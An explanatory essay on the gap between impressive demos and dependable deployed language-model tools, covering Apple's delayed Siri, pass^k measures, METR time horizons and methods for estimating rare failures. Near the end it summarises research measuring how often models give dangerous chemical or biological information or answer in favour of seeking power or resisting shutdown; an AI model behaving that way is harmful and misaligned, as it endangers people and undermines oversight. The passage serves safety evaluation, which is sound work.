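# The reliability gap between demos and deployed language model tools

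## What a demo shows and what a deployed tool must do

A language model tool is a program that uses a large language model to do a job such as answering customers, writing code or searching a person's mail. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue it. Many language model tools do the job impressively in a demo, where the presenters choose the tasks, inputs and runs to show, but fail in daily use often enough that people cannot depend on them. This difference is called the reliability gap, and it matters to anyone who must decide from a demo or a test score whether to give a tool real work.

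### Apple's Siri, 2024 to 2026

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple presented a version of Siri that could look through a user's mail and messages and act inside apps. In one segment, an Apple director asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri matched the flight details in an email with live flight tracking. Apple then advertised the new features as a reason to buy the iPhone 16. On 7 March 2025, it postponed them, saying, "It's going to take us longer than we thought" (TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025).

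A week later Bloomberg described an internal meeting about the delay, in a story that ran in The Edge Malaysia as *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025). Robby Walker, the senior director in charge of Siri, told staff that the technology worked properly two-thirds to 80% of the time at best. At the same meeting he showed it finding a driver's licence number on command, picking out photos of a particular child, and putting content into an email and adding the recipients. Software that failed between one time in five and one time in three could still produce a good demo. The failure rate is rough, because the figures behind it came from unnamed people and there were no details of which requests Apple had counted.

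Accounts differ on how real Apple's 2024 Siri demo was. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told the Wall Street Journal's Stern (2025), in *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More*, that Apple had filmed real working software, but that its quality fell short once requests went "off the beaten path". iPhone in Canada's *Insiders Say Apple's Siri AI Demo Was Fiction* (2025) reports that unnamed sources told the Apple commentator John Gruber that responses were so slow Apple had to cut the flight segment together from several staged shots. These accounts conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to, since real software can still need many takes.

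In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay 250 million US dollars to settle a class action by iPhone buyers, without admitting wrongdoing, CTV News reported in *Apple agrees to US$250M settlement over AI Siri claims*. The following month Apple (2026) announced "Siri AI", an assistant "rebuilt from the ground up". This was the personalised Siri first announced in 2024, and its launch version would still count as a beta, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). It reached iPhones in September, and early testers mostly liked it. A writer at Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demos with personal data and found that nearly all the tests went as well as Apple's own examples. Techlicious' *Is the New Siri Really Better* reported a clear improvement but found a couple of the headline features still disappointing.

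### What the presenter controls

A demo's presenter makes choices that a user of the deployed tool cannot. Ordinary benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score models, remove only some of those choices.

| | In a demo | In an ordinary benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The presenter picks it | The benchmark's makers fix a set beforehand, and every task counts |
| Wording | Rehearsed | One fixed wording per task |
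| Runs | The presenter can show the best of several | Often a single run, good or bad |
| Data | Clean and prepared | A fixed copy that never changes |
| User | Cooperative, knows the script | None, or a simulated one |
| Consequences | None that last | None that last: the test runs in a sandbox |
| Stopping | The presenter can stop or cut | Nobody steps in, and a failed run counts as failed |

A benchmark score is much better evidence than a demo about how often a tool succeeds on tasks that nobody picked for a demonstration, but it is weak evidence about the other things a deployed tool must do. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks for typically reporting one accuracy number from one run in a fixed environment. A buyer cannot learn from that number whether the tool would succeed at the same task tomorrow, with different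 phrasing, or after somebody changes the database it relies on. Reporting a single run stops the developer from showing only the best attempt, but it also hides how much the attempts differ.

A feature goes through several stages between a staged demo and release, and it helps to ask who is operating it at each one. Gruber's 2025 essay *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* ranks announced features in four stages: the company's own staff demonstrate them to the press; outsiders try them under supervision; developers and enthusiasts run a beta on their own devices; ordinary customers get them. At the 2024 conference, Apple staff demonstrated several AI features live to small groups of journalists, but never the personalised Siri, which put it at stage zero on Gruber's scale. Gruber regrets not noticing this at the time but mostly blames Apple for pitching a story that wasn't true.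 Outsiders can use the scale without inside knowledge, although a feature can pass stage one and still be far from dependable.

### How an agent works, and why its output varies

The question about the flight takes several steps to answer. A tool that works through such steps is an agent, a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. The model only takes in text (or images and sound) and produces more text. The software around it, called the harness or, by some researchers, the scaffold, does everything else. The harness assembles the model's input from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool, such as a mail search or a flight tracker. The model's output is either a reply to the user or a tool call in a set format. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it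 all back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time. A run is one complete attempt, from first input to final result.

To report when the flight lands, an agent would have to search the mail, choose the right message, copy the flight number and query the tracker. A demo phone may have only one message that fits, while a real phone may have a booking, a rebooking and last year's trip. The mother may have forwarded all three from an address that isn't in the contacts. If the agent picks the wrong message, it will look up a real flight and report its landing time, so nothing in the answer will look odd.

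The same request can also produce different results on two runs even when nothing on the phone has changed. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate next token $i$, and the software that serves the model picks one at random with probability proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A high temperature spreads the choice over many tokens, while at temperatures close to zero the software almost always picks the top-scoring token.

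Language models often give different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the provider allowed it, and they list the causes of variation that remain. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on factors such as how many requests the server is handling and how the chip schedules its work. When two tokens have almost equal scores, those last digits can determine which one the model picks. In a chat, the effect may only be a synonym, but in an agent, a changed word in a search query can bring back different results, and every later step builds on them.

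At one of the 2024 press briefings, Gruber watched an Apple representative use a writing feature to make a draft email "more friendly", undo the change and run the feature again. A few words were different the second time, which Gruber reasonably took as a sign that the demo was live.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a tool can do at least some of the time, and researchers usually report it as an average success rate over a set of tasks. Reliability is how dependably the tool does the task correctly, over repeated runs and under the conditions of real use. Software engineers define it more strictly, as the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment. To apply that definition, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and choose the period, which for an agent is often easier to state in runs than in hours. The environment has to be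 the one where the tool will be used, with the users' mail rather than the presenter's. Bloomberg's account of Walker's "two-thirds to 80%" specifies none of this, so the figure, though damning, is closer to a measure of capability.

An average success rate also hides how failures are distributed across requests. Suppose a tool succeeds in 80% of runs over a hundred kinds of request. It may always handle eighty of them and never the other twenty, or it may handle each of them four times in five. In the first case, users learn which requests to avoid. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, describes doing this with the old Siri, using it for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, but for little else. In the second case, users can't predict which requests will fail, so they have to check every result or put up with the errors. The useful measure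 for such a tool is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed.

This is why Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as separate from capability and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. A system with modest capabilities can be highly reliable within its narrow range, as the old Siri presumably was at setting timers, and a very capable system can be unreliable. The two aren't completely separate, because a tool that succeeded every time under all conditions would also be perfectly reliable. But the tools people actually choose between are imperfect, and among those a higher average success rate doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour.

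### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, has used self-driving cars to explain why it takes so long to turn a demo into a product. He did so in an October 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo self-driving car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, in his view, the deployments were still small and not yet economical. Work on self-driving also began long before his ride, as Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986.

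Karpathy calls the difference in reliability between a demo and a deployed tool the "demo-to-product gap" and says it is especially wide where failures have serious consequences. He describes closing it as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work as the one before. A demo that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three.

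A tool with $n$ nines of reliability has a failure rate of $f = 10^{-n}$. If each nine takes the same effort $c$, reaching a failure rate of $f$ takes $c \log_{10}(1/f)$, so equal effort produces less and less visible progress. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine failures from every hundred runs, while going from 99% to 99.9% takes just as much work and removes fewer than one. By the same formula, Apple's Siri, at two-thirds to 80%, had between 0.5 and 0.7 of a nine.

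Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work is a practitioner's recollection, and his numbers were loose. He put the progress during five years at Tesla at "maybe three nines or two nines". Taken literally, that is one nine every twenty to thirty months, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for other products. The rule also assumes that the design can reach the next nine, which fits the Siri case badly. Federighi told Spoonauer (2025), in *Apple WWDC Interview*, that Apple had spent months improving its first design and found that more time would not bring it up to standard, so the company moved to a second.

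Patel pressed Karpathy on whether cars are a fair comparison. Karpathy had already argued that serious production code can also do great harm when it fails, since an error can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. He exempted much "vibe coding", casual work where the result matters little. By Patel's figures, human drivers make a mistake about once in seven years, and a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy answered that software is in some ways "a much harder problem", because it is broader than driving. Patel also suggested that much of the decade had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, so putting them to new work might be more like taking a finished car to another city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the models really provide without further work. He conceded that another copy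 of a model is far cheaper than another car, and that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical.

One perfect drive or one perfect answer from Siri is still compatible with almost any failure rate that isn't enormous. Self-driving cars are a weaker guide to how long software agents will take to become reliable because, unlike with a car in traffic, developers can rerun an agent thousands of times in a sandbox and users can often undo what it did. Karpathy's forecast of a decade is also for agents that one could take on like an employee or an intern, which is a higher standard than a tool that only sorts invoices has to meet. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, pointed out that Karpathy's definition of an agent is not the only one in use.

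### Reviewed output and unattended action

How reliable a tool must be depends on whether a person checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a person, who reviews and approves the output before it takes effect, from tools whose output is the final action, such as a customer-service chatbot or a workflow that runs overnight. They credit human review for the widespread use of coding assistants despite their errors. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs on its own.

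A tool that handles 90% of requests correctly makes 100 errors in 1,000 requests if no one reviews its work. If a reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors, 10 get through, the same number as from an unreviewed tool that is 99% reliable. The reviewer therefore adds one of Karpathy's nines of reliability.

Reviewing the tool's output takes time. If a task takes $s$ minutes by hand and checking the tool's attempt takes $r$, then with a success rate $p$ the average task takes $r + (1-p)s$ minutes, including the time the reviewer spends redoing failed attempts. This is faster than doing everything by hand only when $r < ps$. For a ten-minute task and a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, checking has to take less than nine minutes, which is easy for a draft email but may be impossible for a subtle piece of code.

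It isn't always obvious which kind of tool one has. Karpathy suspects that driverless cars still depend on people, who help remotely more than passengers realise, though he admits he doesn't know Waymo's particulars. Siri has the opposite problem. A user who asks when a flight lands sees the answer before acting on it, but can only check it by finding the email and looking up the flight. That is the job the user wanted to hand over, so most people will drive to the airport without checking.

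## The arithmetic of repeated and chained success

Researchers who run the same task several times can report two very different numbers: pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. They use pass@k for programming because unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, can pick out a good attempt from many. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where a tool has to get the same request right every time.

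A recorded demo resembles pass@k because the presenter can film several takes and show the one that worked, whereas a service resembles pass^k because customers see every failure. Suppose Siri had a two-thirds chance of success on every request, the lower figure from Apple's internal meeting, and that each attempt was independent. The chance of at least one success in five takes would have been $1-(1/3)^5$, or 99.6%. A user who made the same request on five different days would have had a $(2/3)^5$, or 13%, chance of getting five good answers. A live demo allows no retakes, but the presenter can still rehearse and drop the requests that fail.

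A tester can estimate both measures from the same runs. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeed, there are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose *k* of the runs. Of these choices, $\binom{c}{k}$ contain only successes and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ contain only failures, so the estimates are

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

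which the tester then averages over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass@2 comes to 27/28, or 96%, and pass^2 to 15/28, or 54%. Simply squaring the success rate would give 56%. That shortcut comes out too high on average, because luck in the number of successes inflates the square, whereas the formulas above are right on average. They do get noisy when *k* is close to *n*. With eight runs, a task adds to pass^8 only if all eight succeeded.

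### Two agents with the same average

An 80% average can come from an agent A that solves every task four times in five, or from an agent B that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. The chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is $0.8^8$, or 17%, for A, and 80% for B. If a presenter runs each task eight times and keeps the best attempt, A succeeds on practically every task and B still succeeds on only 80%. A therefore makes the better demo, even though B is more useful to anyone who knows which tasks it can do.

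The general rule is that pass^k is at least the average success rate to the power *k*. Let $p_i$ be the success rate on task $i$ and $\mu$ the average over tasks. If runs of the same task are independent, pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$. Since the curve $x^k$ bends upward, averaging after taking the power gives at least as much as taking the power of the average (this is Jensen's inequality). For two runs the difference is exactly the variance of the success rates:

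$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}2 = \mu^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

Agent A's success rate has no variance across tasks, so its average probability of succeeding on all *k* attempts is the minimum, $\mu^k$. Agent B has the most variance that an 80% average permits, so its probability is the maximum, $\mu$, for every *k*. The same variance lowers pass@k, because extra attempts don't help on tasks that an agent never solves.

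Real agents fall in between. METR, a nonprofit research group, ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Across METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. This count comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), as cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Some of the agreement could come from shared causes, such as a server fault that spoils every run in a batch. Zhao found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches, but the test was too weak to support a firm conclusion.

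### GPT-4o on τ-bench

τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, working from hidden instructions such as to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed for the cheapest version. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes a database through a set of tools, and has to follow a written policy. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. There were 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

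In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. For retail, pass^8 was only about 25%. That is a steep drop, but if GPT-4o had succeeded 61% of the time on every task, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or 2%. The actual figure was about twelve times that because the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. One mixture that fits both numbers is a quarter of tasks that the agent always solved and three-quarters that it solved 48% of the time. Other mixtures fit too, but nearly all the runs of eight straight successes must have come from tasks on which it rarely failed, since even a task with a 90% success rate produces such a run only 43% of the time.

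The simulated customer's wording also varied between runs, so the 25% reflects both GPT-4o's own inconsistency and its sensitivity to customers' phrasing. A real service faces both. The scoring was lenient in one respect, because an agent could pass after processing a return without asking for the confirmation that the policy required. Companies have since adopted the measure. Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) use pass^k in *AgentWorld*, a testing framework from PayPal, and warn against declaring an agent ready after one successful run.

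### Chains of steps

An agent's run is itself a series of steps, so success rates multiply within a run as well as between runs. If every step succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the task, ten steps succeed with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%, and twenty with $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a chain can get before its success rate falls to some level *s*. With success rate *p* per step, the answer is

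$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about seven steps in a row. At 99% per step, it has the same chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Each of Karpathy's nines, if it applies to single steps, therefore lets an agent complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. A small improvement on a benchmark of short tasks can mean a large improvement on long ones.

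The formula assumes that the success rate is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never repairs an error. The second assumption is too pessimistic for most agents. A failed search or a failing unit test often returns an error message, and the agent can try again. If it repairs half of its errors, a 5% error rate per step becomes an effective 2.5%, and the chance of completing twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it repairs four in five, the chance is 82%. But the agent can only repair errors it can detect, unlike the wrong flight in the Siri example.

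Assuming a constant success rate per step can be too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model in this test, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns.

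To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a flawless history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy further. Their explanation is that models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, so earlier mistakes make another more likely. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering mostly did not. In a variant where the model had to carry out all the steps in one turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four.

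Even with reasoning, though, a model can find the same step harder in a longer task. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small multiplications and additions. Each of 100 problems had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, the error rate fell to the level of the short version. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the shared steps when the chain had 96 steps instead of 48. Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the experiment shows why a tester can't predict accuracy on long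 tasks by multiplying out the accuracy measured on short ones.

### Reliability as a Markov chain

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, replace the simple product with a Markov chain, a standard tool in software reliability since long before language models. The chain has a few states for what the agent is doing, such as planning or reading a tool's result, and two final states, success and failure. The agent moves from one state to another with a fixed probability, which the tester estimates by counting moves in recorded runs. The chain represents a repair as a move from a bad state back to a good one.

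A made-up chain with two working states shows how much they matter. While on track, an agent has a 10% chance of finishing the task at each step and a 5% chance of slipping into an error. If every slip is fatal, it finishes two-thirds of its tasks, because finishing is twice as likely as slipping. If it recovers from four slips in five, its overall success rate $x$ must satisfy

$$x = \frac{0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.8\,x}{0.15},$$

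which gives $x = 0.91$. For larger chains, put the probabilities of moving between working states in a matrix $Q$ and those of moving straight to success in a vector $R$. The success rates from each starting state are then $(I-Q)^{-1}R$.

The same chain also gives the chance of finishing within any number of steps and, if repeated runs are independent, pass@k and pass^k. A team can use it to estimate the effect of, say, a backup search tool without rerunning a whole benchmark. The main risk is that the next move depends on more than the current state, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' test, where earlier errors made new ones more likely. To check for this, Tran-Truong and Le test whether adding the previous state improves the predictions, and whether the fitted chain reproduces the distribution of success times. On seven controlled sets of runs, its predicted reliability was within about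 five percentage points of the rate in held-out runs. They leave raw runs from τ-bench and the programming benchmark SWE-bench to future work, so it is unclear how well the method works on messier agents.

### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

Steps are hard to count in real work, so METR measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Nguyen and Fithian write $p(t)$ for the agent's average success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$. If $p(t)$ falls as $t$ grows, the horizon at success rate $q$ is the value of $t$ where $p(t)=q$. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours.

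METR estimates the horizon by fitting a logistic curve to the results. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate as

$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. The chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far, is called the hazard rate, so this is a constant-hazard model. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

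$$p(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad T_q = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's work. An agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 0.32 of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of its 50% horizon, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

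Ord also worked out how long higher reliability would take to arrive. The 50% horizon had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the 99% horizon would reach any given task length about four years after the 50% horizon did, and each additional nine would take two more years. This gives a timetable for Karpathy's march of nines, but it depends on the pace of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would cut the time for each additional nine to about 14 months.

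Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts and judged that they fit about as well as METR's own curves, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.25, and an exponential curve predicts 0.32, but the difference is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. Human testers did better on long tasks than an exponential curve predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%.

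### Whether the hazard is constant

Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, $p(t)=\exp(-(t/s)^\kappa)$, whose hazard can change during a task. The hazard is constant if $\kappa$ is 1, falls if $\kappa$ is smaller and rises if it's larger. The fitted $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the correction within weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". If so, they do better than his first model predicts on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, the ones that matter to anyone who needs high reliability.

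The correction may itself be wrong, for a reason Ord had already mentioned in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half a half-life of four hours. The overall success rate is then 45% at one hour and 36% at two. If the overall hazard were constant, the two-hour rate would be 45% squared, or 20%. The hazard therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because attempts at the hard tasks mostly fail early and leave mostly easy ones. Zhao proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's kind, however precise the data, can rule out a hazard that actually rises within each task.

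If the hazard is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a study by Merlet Echavarría that found it to be only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. A task 2.3 times as long was therefore about as hard as four repeats of the original, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

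Zhao's own analysis also found signs of rising hazards for several leading models, but they disappear in the newer data when only tasks with measured human times are included. Any of these results can be read as a change during the task only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which was not true in the 24- and 48-step experiment. Longer tasks may be harder from the start. The constant-hazard model therefore remains a decent rule of thumb for the middle of the curve, but nobody knows in which direction it errs within a single task.

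The time a task takes humans may not be a uniform measure of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI models and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

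METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% but not at 99%. It says a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to the choice of curve and to broken tasks. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. If 2% of them were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR also notes that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%.

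METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same pace. That is plausible, and Ord's model implies it exactly, since halving the hazard doubles every horizon. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR fits both horizons with a single two-parameter curve. METR acknowledges in its note on limits that the 80% figure therefore isn't fully independent. Even if the 99% horizon does double as fast as the others, its current length can't be worked out from that growth rate alone.

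Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens METR's fitted curve. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Fitting other reasonable curves mostly raises the 80% horizon, by up to 100% for recent models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and finds instead that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten.

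The choice of curve matters far more at 99%. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The logistic slope, $\beta=1$, matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25, and $\kappa=0.6$ is the value Ord treats as typical of AI agents.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
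| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

These curves are far from any data at task lengths like 0.07 seconds, which is shorter than any real job. Ord calculates that the Weibull 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one when both are fitted to METR's results. Yet Hamilton found that the two curves fit about equally well, with each fitting better for seven models. Hamilton roughly estimates that telling them apart by their failures on very easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

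## Estimating rare failures from small tests

When a tool fails less than once in a few thousand runs, most tests of it end without a single failure, and the tester has to work out what a clean record is worth. If the tool fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of a clean record over $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures:

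$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate, with a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
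| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

A tool that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of passing a 300-run test without a failure, but it will fail about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million requests daily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a fault in one message in a million would occur more than 2,500 times a day.

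The bound limits how high the failure rate could be but doesn't estimate the rate itself. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, extra training to write code that compares secret tokens safely. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures with or without the extra training, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Finding out by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate requires about ten million runs.

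The runs also have to be independent and cover a fair sample of requests. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks make 300 runs. But if every task either always succeeds or always fails, the tester has in effect tried only 30 cases, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. METR's repeated runs of the same task mostly ended the same way, so this is a practical problem.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

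A clean test contains more information if the tester measures how close each query came to producing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures among far more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability $p$ that the model gives the bad output. One way is to sample many replies and count. A cheaper way is to choose one particular bad reply and read its probability off the model's token scores.
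2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the point that one query in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert this score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is straight on this plot.

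A straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has at least a $10^{-8}$ probability of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ probability. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for one query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced the bad output, but 100,000 queries should include one that produces it one time in ten.

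Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance and ran them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

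They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that set up an assistant) and 107 multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no test prompt had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

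### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

The low-compute version of step 1 covers only one wording of the bad reply, and sampling replies until a harmful one appears takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single sample can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its top-scoring token, but 74% of them got at least one harmful reply when it was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

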